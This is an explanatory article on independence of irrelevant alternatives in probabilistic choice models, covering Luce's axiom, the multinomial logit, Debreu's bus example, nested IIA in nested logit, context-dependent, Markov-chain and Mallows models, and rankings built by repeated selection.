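# Independence of irrelevant alternatives in choice models and in rankings built by repeated choice

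## What does independence of irrelevant alternatives say about a choice?

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose a diner who can order only soup or salad picks soup three times as often as salad. Under IIA, the diner still picks soup three times as often as salad after the kitchen adds a pie. Orders for soup and salad may both fall, but they fall by the same proportion. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce put the condition at the centre of *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), and it underlies the multinomial logit, a standard statistical model of choice among several options. It also matters for rankings, because a person can rank items by choosing one, setting it aside and choosing again from the rest. Luce added this step as a separate postulate.

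### Choice models

Theories of this kind use probabilities because people do not always make the same choice. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, cite an experiment by Sippel in which 11 of 12 subjects chose differently when they were offered the same options again.

A choice set is the collection of items on offer when someone makes a choice. A choice model is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each item from every possible choice set. Here p(i,T) is the probability of choosing item i from the set T, and p(S,T) is the probability that the chosen item is in a subset S of T, which is the sum of p(j,T) over the items j in S. These probabilities can represent how often one person picks each item over many occasions, or the share of a population that picks it.

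This definition does not connect choices from one set to choices from another. With three items, a choice model has five free numbers, one for each of the three pairs and two for the full set. With ten items, it has 4,097. A theory of choice has to reduce that number by relating what people choose from one set to what they choose from another.

One such connection comes from random utility models, in which each item receives a random score and the chooser takes the item with the highest score. The scores may be correlated, but their joint distribution stays the same whatever is on offer. Adding an item can therefore never raise the probability of choosing another one, because an item with the top score in a large set also has the top score in any smaller set that contains it. This restriction is fairly loose, and IIA is much tighter.

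### Constant odds and Luce's choice axiom

In symbols, IIA is the requirement that for any two items i and j, and any two choice sets S and T that both contain them,

p(i,S) / p(j,S) = p(i,T) / p(j,T).

Only the ratio has to stay constant. The probabilities themselves will normally fall as the choice set grows.

Luce's choice axiom looks different at first. It applies to any choice set T, any smaller choice set S inside it and any item i in S:

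p(i,T) = p(S,T) × p(i,S).

Under the axiom, the chance of choosing i from T equals p(S,T), the chance that the choice lands in S, times the chance of choosing i when only S is on offer. Dividing both sides by p(S,T) turns the axiom into a claim about conditional probability. The chance of choosing i from the short menu S must equal the chance that someone who faced the long menu T chose i, given that the choice fell in S. A person might well behave differently in these two situations.

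The axiom and IIA are equivalent if every item has a positive probability in every choice set that contains it, an assumption with the name positivity. To get from the axiom to constant odds, take i and j in S, with S inside T. The axiom gives

p(i,T) = p(S,T) × p(i,S) and p(j,T) = p(S,T) × p(j,S).

Dividing one equation by the other cancels p(S,T), so the odds of i against j are the same in S and T. If neither of two choice sets contains the other, the same result follows from comparing each with the pair {i, j}, which both contain.

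For the other direction, IIA gives, for every j in S,

p(i,T) × p(j,S) = p(i,S) × p(j,T).

When these equations are summed over all j in S, the terms p(j,S) on the left add up to one and the terms p(j,T) on the right add up to p(S,T). This gives p(i,T) = p(i,S) × p(S,T), which is the axiom.

Sources differ slightly on whom to credit for this result. Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2024), in *A stricter canon*, attribute the whole equivalence to Luce's 1959 book. Lambrecht (2020), in *Independence of Alternatives in ranking models*, credits Luce with the step from the axiom to constant odds and Breitmoser (2019) with the equivalence.

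### The multinomial logit

Under positivity the axiom leaves only one possible form for the choice model, and the derivation takes a line. Let U be the set of all items, assumed finite, and give each item the weight v(i) = p(i,U). Apply the axiom with U as the larger set and solve for p(i,S):

p(i,S) = p(i,U) / p(S,U) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) over all j in S).

If all choice probabilities are positive, independence of irrelevant alternatives implies the multinomial logit, in which each item i has a fixed positive weight v(i) and is chosen with probability proportional to that weight. Conversely, every multinomial logit satisfies independence, because the odds of i against j are v(i)/v(j) in every choice set that contains both. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit for ten items has nine free parameters, while an unrestricted choice model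 has 4,097. Econometricians usually write the weight as the exponential of a utility, which keeps it positive.

Take three items with weights a = 3, b = 1 and c = 1. The choice probabilities are:

| Choice set | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| a, b | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| a, c | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |
| b, c | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The odds of a against b are 3 to 1 both with c available (0.60 to 0.20) and without it (0.75 to 0.25). Removing c splits its probability of 0.20 between the other two in the same ratio, with 0.15 going to a and 0.05 to b. The axiom also holds, because the choice from all three items falls in {a, b} with probability 0.80, and 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, the probability of choosing a from all three.

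Every multinomial logit is also a random utility model, a result that Gul and colleagues trace to Block and Marschak (1960). The usual construction takes the logarithm of each item's weight and adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that an item has the highest total is then exactly its logit probability.

The derivation relies on the axiom holding across all choice sets, but data often cover only some of them. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues point out that if no choice set in the collection contains another (single items aside), the axiom places no restriction on the choice probabilities. In a survey that offers only pairs, people might choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each with odds of 3 to 1. No weights can produce that cycle, yet it breaks neither the axiom nor IIA, because no two of the pairs have two items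 in common. For weights to exist when only pairs are offered, the odds multiplied around any cycle of items must also equal one. The odds in the table meet this condition, since 3 × 1 × 1/3 = 1, but the survey's cycle gives 27.

### When some probabilities are zero

The logit never assigns an option a probability of zero. This is awkward in practice because, as Horan notes in *Extended Luce Rules*, data on anything from consumer purchases to trade flows almost always include options that nobody picks. Sometimes the sample is too small to catch a rare choice, but in other cases the zero is real. For example, hardly anyone offered two lottery tickets for the same prize will knowingly take the one with the smaller chance of winning.

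When some choice probabilities are zero, some odds become 0/0 and are undefined. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that requiring constant odds only where the ratio is defined is still equivalent to the choice axiom. The form of the choice model does change, however. They show that the axiom without positivity is equivalent to a choice in two stages. A fixed preference order, with ties allowed, first picks out the best items on offer, and the chooser then picks among those with probabilities proportional to their weights.

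Suppose a and b tie for best, with weights 3 and 1, while d and e tie on a lower level with equal weights. When the choice set is {a, b, d, e}, their probabilities are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. When it is {d, e}, d and e each have probability 0.5. So an item can have zero probability in one choice set and a substantial probability in another, which the plain logit rules out.

If every item has a positive chance of being chosen over each other item in a pair, the axiom implies that every item also has a positive probability in larger sets. Suppose p(i,T) = 0 for some item i in a larger set T. For any other item j in T, the axiom gives 0 = p(i,{i,j}) × (p(i,T) + p(j,T)). The first factor is positive, so p(j,T) must be zero. This would hold for every j, so all the probabilities in T would be zero and could not add up to one.

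Horan complains that much of the later literature overlooked how Luce handled zero probabilities in 1959. If one item in the choice set always beats another when only those two are offered, Luce's version of the axiom lets one remove the losing item without changing the probabilities of the rest.

### Luce's case for the axiom, and Arrow's condition

Luce's argument began with choices that involve no chance. If someone compares two items by a criterion such as preference, adding or removing other items should not change the comparison. Lambrecht quotes this passage and also records Luce's admission that the probabilistic analogue of the idea "is not perfectly clear". Luce proposed constant odds as that analogue. The intuition does not by itself establish constant odds, because one could try to capture a comparison between two items by means other than a ratio of first-choice probabilities.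 Luce still stood by the axiom twenty years after first proposing it, calling it "a canon of probabilistic rationality", meaning a standard for consistent choice whether or not people always meet it.

Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name applies to voting rules, which turn the rankings of all the voters into one ranking for the group. It requires the group's order of x and y to depend only on how each voter orders x and y, so that voters who change their minds only about a third candidate, z, cannot reverse it. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule can meet this condition, always return a consistent ranking and respect unanimous preferences unless one voter dictates the result. Luce's IIA does not involve combining votes, and it is easy to satisfy, since any list of positive weights will do. Luce nonetheless described the choice axiom in 1977 as a natural probabilistic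 formulation of Arrow's principle, while Ray (1973) had put the two in different categories. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, who quote both, find a precise link between the choice axiom and a different condition, which Arrow placed on individual choice. In its simplest form, this condition says that if someone's pick from a large set is still available in a smaller one, that person picks it again. It yields the preference order in their two-stage result, which does not use the voting condition.

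### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book in 1960 and attacked the axiom with an example about recorded music. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) lists the original options as a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors. Later writers replaced these with a car, a blue bus and a red bus.

Suppose a traveller takes the car half the time when the alternative is a blue bus, and also when it is a red bus. The traveller doesn't care about colour, so the split between the two buses is even too. When all three are available, the pairwise odds are all 1 to 1, so under IIA the three weights are equal and each option gets one third. Adding a bus that differs only in colour has cut the car's share from 1/2 to 1/3, and with ten colours of bus it would fall to 1/11. It is more believable that the car keeps its half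 and the buses get a quarter each. But then the odds of the car against the blue bus are 2 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, which violates IIA. The red bus is a near-copy of the blue one, so it should take its share mostly from the blue bus, but under IIA it has to take the same proportion from the car as from the blue bus.

A traveller who is not at all confused can produce the believable outcome by preferring any bus to the car on half of all days, preferring the car to any bus on the other half, and tossing a coin between buses. This is a random utility model, so Debreu's example shows that choosing the highest of several random scores does not imply IIA.

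The problem also arises without exact copies. Gul and colleagues describe three airlines, r, s and t. Airline r flies to two destinations, s only to the first and t only to the second. The traveller is indifferent between the destinations and does not care which airline makes the trip. Against s alone, r gets all the trips to the second destination and half of those to the first, so its choice probability is 3/4. Against t alone, it is also 3/4. When all three are available, r shares both routes and its probability is 1/2. The pairwise probabilities for r are the same as those for item a in the table above, with weights 3, 1 and 1. The logit therefore predicts 0.60 for r and unchanged odds of r against s, but those odds fall from 3:1 to 2:1.

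A defender of the axiom can answer that the modeller has listed the wrong items. If "bus" is one option and "car" is another, constant odds may hold again. In the airline case, too, the underlying choice between destinations follows a logit. Gul and colleagues partly accept this, and in their own model the chooser first picks an attribute by a logit-type rule and then picks an item that has it. But they caution that the grouping depends on the chooser. For someone who cares about colour, a red bus and a blue bus are not duplicates, and the analyst can learn this only from the choices. The reply therefore saves the axiom for a well-chosen list of items, but much then depends on how the modeller chooses the list.

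The objection was serious for applied work, because statisticians had adopted the logit largely for its convenience. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, praised the logit's computational simplicity but called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed an estimation method that does not impose it. Another answer, the nested logit, keeps the odds constant among similar items, such as the buses, but not between a bus and the car.

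## What is nested IIA, and which choice models have it?

Nested IIA requires constant odds within one chosen subset of the items, such as the buses in Debreu's objection. An item outside the subset may take probability away from the members, but it has to take the same proportion from each. The term comes from Ragain and Ugander (2019, first circulated in 2018), who build models of rankings out of choice models. Their paper, *Choosing to Rank*, seeks choice models flexible enough to break IIA and uses nested IIA to describe structure that such models can still have.

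### Local IIA

Luce's choice axiom has to hold for every choice set T and every smaller set S inside it. Local IIA is the same equation for a single S and a single T:

p(i,T) = p(S,T) × p(i,S) for every i in S.

In the believable outcome of the bus example, the car still has probability 0.5, each bus has probability 0.25, and every pair splits evenly. Let T be all three vehicles. If S is the two buses, local IIA holds, because each bus's probability of 0.25 is the probability of choosing some bus from T, 0.5, times the probability of choosing that bus from S, 0.5. If S is the car and the blue bus, local IIA fails. The choice from T falls in S with probability 0.75, and the car is chosen from S with probability 0.5, so local IIA would require the car's probability in T to be 0.375, but it is 0.5.

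Ragain and Ugander's printed definition swaps two terms and reads p(i,S) = p(S,T) × p(i,T). They cannot have meant this, because summing both sides over the members of S gives 1 = p(S,T)², which holds only if nobody ever chooses anything outside S. Their derivation just before the definition has the terms in the right order.

### Two versions of nested IIA

Local IIA for one pair of sets gives no information about other choice sets. The odds between two buses might be the same with and without the car while a third bus is available, and then differ once the third bus has gone. Ragain and Ugander therefore defined nested IIA as local IIA that survives such removals. For every set R of items taken out of S,

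p(i, T − R) = p(S − R, T − R) × p(i, S − R) for every i still in S,

where T − R means T without the members of R.

This definition removes only members of S, so everything in T outside S stays available. Suppose there are four items, a, b, c and d, and S contains a and b. The odds of a against b are 3 to 1 both when only those two are available and when all four are. But the odds rise to 9 to 1 when c is available without d, and fall to 1 to 1 when d is available without c. Both outside items affect the odds of a against b, but the published definition doesn't capture this because it never removes c or d.

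The proofs in the same paper rely on more than this. They start from any subset T of the full set of items and use the equation

p(i,T) = p(S∩T, T) × p(i, S∩T) for every i in S∩T,

where S∩T is the set of members of S that are on offer in T. A model that satisfies this equation for every T containing at least one member of S has nested IIA on every choice set. That is the property tested below. In the example with four items it fails at {a, b, c}. The two versions differ only when at least two items lie outside S. With a single outside item, any choice set that contains it can be missing only members of S, and any choice set without it lies wholly inside S, where the equation is trivially true.

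If i and j are two members of S with positive probabilities, dividing their equations gives

p(i,T) / p(j,T) = p(i, S∩T) / p(j, S∩T).

So the odds between two members of S can depend only on which other members of S are present. This is weaker than requiring IIA inside S, which would also stop a third bus from changing the odds between the first two. Every choice model has the property when S is a single item or the whole collection. But a model with positive probabilities that has it for every pair of items satisfies full IIA, because S∩T is then just the pair.

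### Nested logit

The nested logit sorts the items into non-overlapping groups called nests and treats a choice as if the chooser picked a nest and then an item from it. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, credit the model to Ben-Akiva in 1973 and McFadden in 1978. McFadden used it in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* for housing, where many alternatives resemble one another.

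Give each item a positive weight w(i) and each nest a positive number λ, its dissimilarity parameter. If i belongs to nest N, then

p(i,T) = [W(N,T) / sum of W(M,T) over all nests M] × [w(i) / sum of w(j) over j in N∩T],

W(N,T) = (sum of w(j) over j in N∩T)^λ,

with W(N,T) equal to zero if no member of N is on offer. In terms of utilities, w(i) is the exponential of V(i)/λ, where V(i) is the utility of item i before any random noise. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis*, a guide to estimating these models, calls the choice of nest the upper model and the choice within a nest the lower model.

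The formula implies nested IIA on every choice set. The first bracket is p(N∩T, T), the probability that the choice from T falls in N. The second bracket depends only on the available members of N, so it stays the same if we remove everything outside N from T. The first bracket then equals one, so the second must be p(i, N∩T). Multiplying the two brackets gives p(i, T) = p(N∩T, T) · p(i, N∩T), as nested IIA requires. Within a nest, the model also satisfies IIA, because the odds between two members i and j are always w(i)/w(j).

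Suppose the blue bus and the red bus share a nest with λ = 0.5, the car is in another nest, and all three have equal utilities. With every V set to zero, every weight is one, so the bus nest has the value (1 + 1)^0.5, or about 1.414, and the car's nest has the value 1. The car's probability is 1/2.414 = 0.414, and each bus gets half of the remaining 0.586, or 0.293. When only two of the vehicles are available, each has probability 1/2. Adding the red bus therefore changes the odds of the car against the blue bus from 1:1 to about 1.41:1, while the odds between the two buses are 1:1 with or without the car.

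The dissimilarity parameter determines how close the model comes to the answer that Debreu's critics of the logit would expect:

| λ for the buses | Car | Each bus | Odds of car to blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.259 | 1.87 |
| close to 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.00 |

The nested logit is an ordinary logit when λ = 1. In the limit as λ approaches zero, the second bus takes all its probability from the first bus.

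As the lecture slides *Generalized Extreme Value Models* point out, the odds between items in two different nests depend on the options in those two nests but not on any other nest. If a train with the same utility is added in its own nest, the car and the train each get 0.293 and each bus gets 0.207, so the odds of the car against the blue bus are still 1.41 to 1. Any union of nests therefore also has the nested IIA property, including the set of the car and both buses, even though IIA fails inside that set. The set containing only the car and the blue bus does not have it, because the red bus is outside the set and changes the odds.

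Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, note that the nested logit is a random utility model if every λ is above zero and no greater than one. Nested IIA doesn't need that limit. Suppose the buses have weight 1 each and λ = 2, and the car's nest has the value 9. The blue bus has probability 0.10 against the car alone. When the red bus is added, the bus nest has the value 4, and each bus has probability half of 4/13, or 0.154. No random utility model allows an added option to raise the blue bus's probability in this way, but the odds between the buses remain constant, so nested IIA still holds.

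Kohli and Jedidi also prove that nested logits are equivalent to preference trees. Preference trees are a special case of elimination by aspects, Tversky's model in which the chooser picks a feature at random, discards every item without it and repeats until one item is left. Kovach and Tserenjigmid, however, write that elimination by aspects is "disjoint from nested logit". Whether these claims conflict depends largely on how many choice sets the models have to match. Kohli and Jedidi convert the parameters of one model into those of the other using the total attractiveness of each nest, which changes with the items on offer, so a conversion that works for one choice set may not work for another.

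In a two-level tree, the value of a nest is a constant plus the sum of the weights of its available members. In the nested logit, it is the sum raised to the power λ. With bus weights of 4 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the nested logit values the bus nest at 2 with only the first bus available, 1 with only the second and 2.24 with both. A tree that matches the first two values and the odds between the buses gives 2.33 with both. Calling the two models "disjoint" still slightly overstates the difference, since a tree can reproduce every probability in the example with equal buses. The dispute doesn't affect nested IIA, because in both models the relative chances within a nest depend only on its available members.

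### Recovering the nests from choices

In most applications the researcher decides on the nests in advance. It may be unclear whether car buyers group vehicles by brand, body type or country of origin, and a wrong guess distorts the estimates of what people would switch to. Kovach and Tserenjigmid asked what researchers can learn about the nests from choices alone.

They call two items similar if the odds between them are the same in every choice set that contains both. Their main axiom, Independence of Symmetric Alternatives, says that adding a third item x to a choice set containing a and b must not change the odds of a against b if x is similar to both or to neither. If x is similar to only one of them, the odds can change. A second axiom, Independence of Asymmetric Alternatives, rules out a change in that case too, and the two axioms together are equivalent to IIA. Without the second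 axiom, adding a red bus can change the odds of the blue bus against the car, because the red bus is similar to the blue bus but not to the car.

Under the first axiom, similarity divides the items into separate groups. Suppose a is similar to x and x is similar to b. In any choice set that contains all three, the odds of a against b are the odds of a against x times the odds of x against b, both of which are fixed. By the axiom, adding x to a choice set that contains a and b but not x would not change the odds of a against b, so the odds have the same value in those sets too. Therefore a and b are similar.

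Kovach and Tserenjigmid then prove that the axiom yields a two-stage model, which they call nested stochastic choice. It has the same form as the nested logit, except that the value of a nest can be any positive function of which of its members are on offer. The proof requires at least three items that are all dissimilar to one another, and they give a modified axiom for two nests. The argument for nested IIA above does not depend on the power λ, so every model in this class has nested IIA on every choice set, for each of its nests.

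The property implies little about the appeal of a nest as a whole. In one of Kovach and Tserenjigmid's examples, a nest's value is that of its most eye-catching member. Suppose a moderate product competes evenly with a rival from another nest. Its maker adds a showy luxury version that makes the nest four times as noticeable but has only a tenth of the moderate product's weight within the nest. The nest's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.8, and the moderate product's rises from 0.50 to 0.8 × 1/1.1, or about 0.73. No nested logit has this rule, and they need a further axiom to single out the nested logit. They argue that the usual textbook account, with IIA inside nests and independence from other nests, describes the wider class.

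In the earlier example with two buses, a car and a train, the car and the train are "similar" only in the narrow sense that nothing in the model changes the odds between them. Two nests of one item each give the same choice probabilities as a single nest in which IIA holds and whose value is the sum of its weights. The paper's uniqueness result excludes such duplicates by allowing at most one nest of that kind.

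Observed choice frequencies never show exactly constant odds, so the method for real data is approximate. For each pair of items, the researcher averages the squared changes in their log odds from one choice set to another. Two items count as similar if this average is below a cutoff. Different cutoffs give different groupings, and the researcher keeps those in which similarity is transitive. There are at most as many of these as there are items, so for seven items the researcher keeps at most seven of the 877 possible groupings.

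A two-part score then determines which candidate grouping is chosen. The first part measures changes in the odds between items in the same nest. On its own, it would favour splitting the items too finely, since a nest with one item has no internal odds to change. The second part penalises a grouping if the relative probabilities of two nests change when items outside both are added or removed. For example, if a grouping wrongly splits the buses into two nests, removing a bus from one will usually change the other's odds against the car.

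Kovach and Tserenjigmid tested the method on simulated choices among six items in two nests of three, with 400 trials at each of six levels of random error. It found the right nests in every trial at the four lowest levels, in 395 trials at the fifth and in 391 at the highest. This is encouraging, but the simulated data came from a model with nests and included choice frequencies for every choice set, and few surveys vary the choice set so thoroughly.

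The assumption that each item belongs to one nest also matters. Applied researchers sometimes use the cross-nested logit, in which an item can belong partly to several nests. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that if the nests and parameters are unrestricted, this model can reproduce any choice model with positive probabilities. It then has no testable content and need not have nested IIA for any subset beyond the trivial ones.

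### The context-dependent model

Nested logits build the groups into the model. The context-dependent model has no groups to begin with, and lets each item on offer raise or lower the appeal of each of the others. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, define it by

p(i,T) = exp(sum of u(i,z) over z in T other than i) / (the same expression summed over all items in T),

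where u(i,z) is the push or pull of item z on the utility of item i. Equivalently, z multiplies the weight of i by exp(u(i,z)). For ten items the model has 89 free parameters, more than the logit but far fewer than an unrestricted choice model. It saves parameters by assuming that the effects of several items simply add up.

If i and j are both in S, the logarithm of their odds in T has two parts. One comes from the members of S that are on offer, and is the same whether or not anything else is available. The other is

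the sum of u(i,z) − u(j,z) over the items z in T that lie outside S.

Nested IIA on every choice set requires the second part to be zero for every T. When T contains only i, j and one outside item z, this means u(i,z) = u(j,z). Conversely, if that equality holds for all members i and j of S and every outside item z, the second part is always zero. The context-dependent model therefore has nested IIA on every choice set exactly when each outside item shifts the utility of all members of S by the same amount.

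Different outside items may produce different shifts. Ragain and Ugander's proof of their proposition on this model uses the same shift for every outside item, which is sufficient but not necessary. The published form of nested IIA requires only that the outside shifts cancel when all the outside items are present, as in the example where c tripled the odds of a against b and d cut them to a third.

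Members of S can still affect each other. Let S be {a, b, c}, and suppose that c doubles the weight of a but does not change that of b, while an outside item d halves the weights of all three. Adding c to the choice set then doubles the odds of a against b, while adding d does not change them. So S has nested IIA, but IIA does not hold within it. If the equal-shift condition holds for every S, each item z multiplies the weights of all the others by the same factor m(z). The odds of i against j are then m(j)/m(i) in every choice set, so the model is a logit with weights 1/m(i).

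It is hard to judge whether the condition holds in data from a narrow range of choice sets. Seshadri and colleagues consider a choice among three items with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under IIA, these determine every pairwise probability, and the first item beats either of the others by 8 to 1. In the context-dependent model, any pairwise probabilities are compatible with the three-item ones. Seshadri and colleagues also prove that choice sets of a single size never determine all the model's parameters, however many choices one observes. Parameters estimated from real choices will almost never satisfy the equalities exactly, so for this model nested IIA is at best an approximation and needs to be tested.

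### Pairwise choice Markov chains

Ragain and Ugander (2016), in *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains*, proposed a choice model that one can picture as attention moving among the available items. Attention moves from item i to item j at a rate q(i,j), and the probability of choosing an item is the long-run share of time that attention spends on it. Removing an item from the choice set deletes the moves to and from it and leaves the other rates unchanged. The model includes the logit as a special case but can also represent cycles in which people tend to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

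This flexibility can improve prediction. The fitted model's prediction error was 36.2% lower than the logit's on 5,029 commuting choices from the San Francisco Bay Area, and 46.5% lower on 3,157 shopping trips. But these results are for the general model, and do not show that any subset of the travel options has nested IIA.

*Choosing to Rank* claims in Proposition 4 that if the items are divided into blocks so that the rates between any two blocks are constant, each block has nested IIA. Constant here means that when i and j are in different blocks, the rate from i to j depends only on which blocks they are in.

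To check this with three items, let a and b form one block and c another. Attention moves from a to b at rate 1 and from b to a at rate 3, and every rate to or from c is 1. The condition holds because the rates from c to a and from c to b are equal, and so are the rates from a to c and from b to c.

With only a and b on offer, long-run balance requires the flow from a to b to equal the flow back. So p(a) × 1 = p(b) × 3, and the odds are 3 to 1. With all three on offer, the flow out of each item has to equal the flow in:

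- for a: 2 p(a) = 3 p(b) + p(c)
- for b: 4 p(b) = p(a) + p(c)
- for c: 2 p(c) = p(a) + p(b)

The probabilities add up to one, so the last equation gives p(c) = 1/3. Solving the others gives p(a) = 7/15 and p(b) = 3/15. The odds of a against b have fallen from 3:1 to 7:3. Local IIA would require p(a) to be 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, which is more than 7/15. The proposition is therefore false under both the published definition and the stronger one.

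This happens because attention can also move between a and b through c. When it returns from c, it is equally likely to land on either, which pulls their odds towards 1 to 1. If all the rates to and from c are r instead of 1, the odds of a against b become (6 + r) to (2 + r), which is only 4 to 3 at r = 10. The probability of c is 1/3 for every r.

That last fact is close to what the 2016 paper proved. Its Proposition 3 takes two such models with the same blocks and the same rates between blocks, and shows that each block has the same total probability in both, whatever the rates inside the blocks. Changing the rates between a and b in the example therefore cannot change their joint probability of 2/3, but it can change how that probability is split between them. The proposition does not establish whether the split stays the same when c is removed. The proof of Proposition 4 cites this result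 for the full nested IIA equation, but the result does not prove that equation. *PCMC-Net* (2019), which makes the rates depend on features of the items, restates the block property in its correct, more limited sense.

The counterexample has the same pattern as Debreu's recordings, where two performances of the same Beethoven symphony fare equally well against a Debussy quartet although the listener prefers one performance to the other. Ragain and Ugander introduced the blocks in 2016 to handle that case. Here a and b each split evenly with c, and a beats b by 3 to 1, a pattern that no logit can produce.

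However, the chain does not fully resolve Debreu's objection. With constant rates between blocks, the Debussy quartet's probability still drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when the second Beethoven recording is added, as in the logit. The chain does keep each block's total probability unchanged when every type of item gains the same number of copies, such as three cups each of coffee, tea and milk in place of one.

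The proposition becomes true under a certain condition. Suppose attention can move both ways between S and every outside item, at constant rates between blocks. Each member of S then receives the same flow from outside, but its outflow is proportional to its own probability, because all members lose attention to the outside at the same rate. The outside items leave the odds unchanged only if these flows balance for each member, which requires all the members to be equally likely when offered by themselves. For the property to hold in every choice set, the rates in both directions must be equal for each pair in S. Identical cups of coffee meet this requirement, but two recordings of different quality do not.

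Constant rates are not necessary for nested IIA either. Suppose that, in the example, attention moves from c to a at rate 1.5 and from c to b at rate 0.5, with the other rates unchanged. The return flow to a is now three times the flow to b, which matches their odds in the pair, and the probabilities are 1/2 for a, 1/6 for b and 1/3 for c. Nested IIA holds for {a, b} even though the rates from c to a and b now differ.

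### The Mallows choice rule

The Mallows choice rule begins with a fixed reference ranking of all the items and makes choices that tend to agree with it. In the form that Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2020), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, give, the probability of choosing i from T is proportional to

exp(−θ × the number of items in T that stand above i in the reference ranking),

where θ is a positive number. The best available item has weight 1, the next has weight exp(−θ), and each further step down multiplies the weight by exp(−θ) again. Repeated choice by this rule produces the Mallows model, a standard statistical model of rankings.

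Suppose the reference ranking is a, b, c, d, and θ is set so that each step down halves the weight. From {a, b, c}, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the odds of a against c are 4 to 1. From {a, c}, they are 2 to 1. IIA fails because removing b moves c up one place. Removing d from the full set doesn't change the odds of a against c, because d ranks below both. In general, the odds between two items depend only on how many of the available items are between them in the reference ranking.

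A subset S has nested IIA exactly when it is a block of neighbours in the reference ranking, such as {b, c, d} or {a, b}. No outside item stands between two members of a block, so only other members can affect the odds between them, and the block has nested IIA on every choice set. If S is not a block, some outside item z stands between two members i and j, and adding z to the pair changes their odds.

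Inside a block of three or more, IIA fails, just as it did for a and c. The blocks also overlap, unlike the nests of a nested logit. By Kovach and Tserenjigmid's test, a is similar to b and b is similar to c, because neighbours have constant odds, but a is not similar to c. Their main axiom fails here because b is similar to both a and c yet changes the odds between them. Nested stochastic choice can still reproduce the Mallows rule for three or four items, by using two nests of neighbours, but not for five or more. Odds must be constant inside a nest, which limits each nest to two neighbours, so five or more items need at least three nests. A nest between two others then changes the odds between them, which cannot happen in nested stochastic choice.

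## How does repeated choice produce a ranking or a top-k list?

Someone can rank a set of items by choosing the first, setting it aside, choosing the next from the rest, and repeating until one item is left. Ragain and Ugander call this procedure repeated selection. It can lead to many different choice sets, but a choice model gives the probability of choosing each item from any of them, so any choice model can produce rankings.

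Let U be the set of all n items, and let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be a ranking of them from first to last. Its probability under repeated selection is

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁, U) × p(x₂, U − {x₁}) × p(x₃, U − {x₁, x₂}) × … × p(xₙ₋₁, {xₙ₋₁, xₙ}).

There are n − 1 factors, because the last item has no rival. The ranking b, d, a, c of four items, for example, has probability

p(b, {a, b, c, d}) × p(d, {a, c, d}) × p(a, {a, c}).

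A top-k list records only the first k items, in order, and its probability is the product of the first k factors.

### The assumption inside the product

The probability of any ranking is always the chance of its first item, times the chance of its second item given the first, times the chance of its third given the first two, and so on. Repeated selection adds the assumption that each of these chances depends on which items remain, not on the order in which the earlier ones were removed. For example, once a and b are removed, the odds of c against d must be the same whether a was removed before b or after it.

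This condition places no restriction on the second choice, because the remaining set shows which item was chosen first. Repeated selection can therefore represent voters who start with one party's candidate and may well put that party's other candidate second. The restriction begins with the third choice, where choosing the same two items in either order leaves the same remaining set. With only three items, the third place is automatic, so every possible distribution over their six rankings meets the condition, as Csiszár (2009) points out in *On L-decomposability of random orderings*.

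The condition can fail with four items. Suppose half of all voters give the ranking abcd and the other half give badc. Once a and b are removed, voters who put a first choose c, and voters who put b first choose d. In repeated selection, however, the choice between c and d can't depend on whether a or b was chosen first. If the choice probabilities match the overall shares, repeated selection picks a or b first with equal probability, then the other of the two, and then c or d with equal probability. Each of abcd, abdc, bacd and badc then has probability 1/4, although no voter gave abdc or bacd. Each half of the voters, taken alone, fits repeated selection perfectly, so the condition can fail for a population even when it holds for every person in it.

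Repeated selection also links rankings to choices people make outside a ranking task. For three items, Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, states the assumption that the probability of the ranking i, j, k equals the probability of choosing i from all three times the probability of choosing j in an independent choice between j and k. Rankings of three items alone cannot test this assumption, because the second probability could equal whatever proportion of the rankings with i first put j second. Testing it requires a separate experiment that offers only j and k. Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, tested the assumption with subjects who compared occupations in pairs or ranked them.

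People may not actually rank from the top down. In *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, Marden (2017) considers it reasonable to assume that they mix several kinds of step, such as picking the worst item, dividing the rest into groups and comparing pairs within each group. Repeated selection can still describe the resulting rankings if their probabilities meet the condition about order.

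### Luce's ranking postulate and L-decomposability

Luce introduced the assumption in 1959 as the ranking postulate. The postulate does not depend on the choice axiom, so a choice model that violates IIA can satisfy the postulate, as a logit can.

Statisticians call a distribution over rankings L-decomposable if some choice model produces it by repeated selection. The term comes from Critchlow, Fligner and Verducci (1991). Marden first ties the term to the choice axiom, which would restrict it to rankings based on a logit, but later applies it to models that violate the axiom. Csiszár's definition is broader and allows any choice probabilities.

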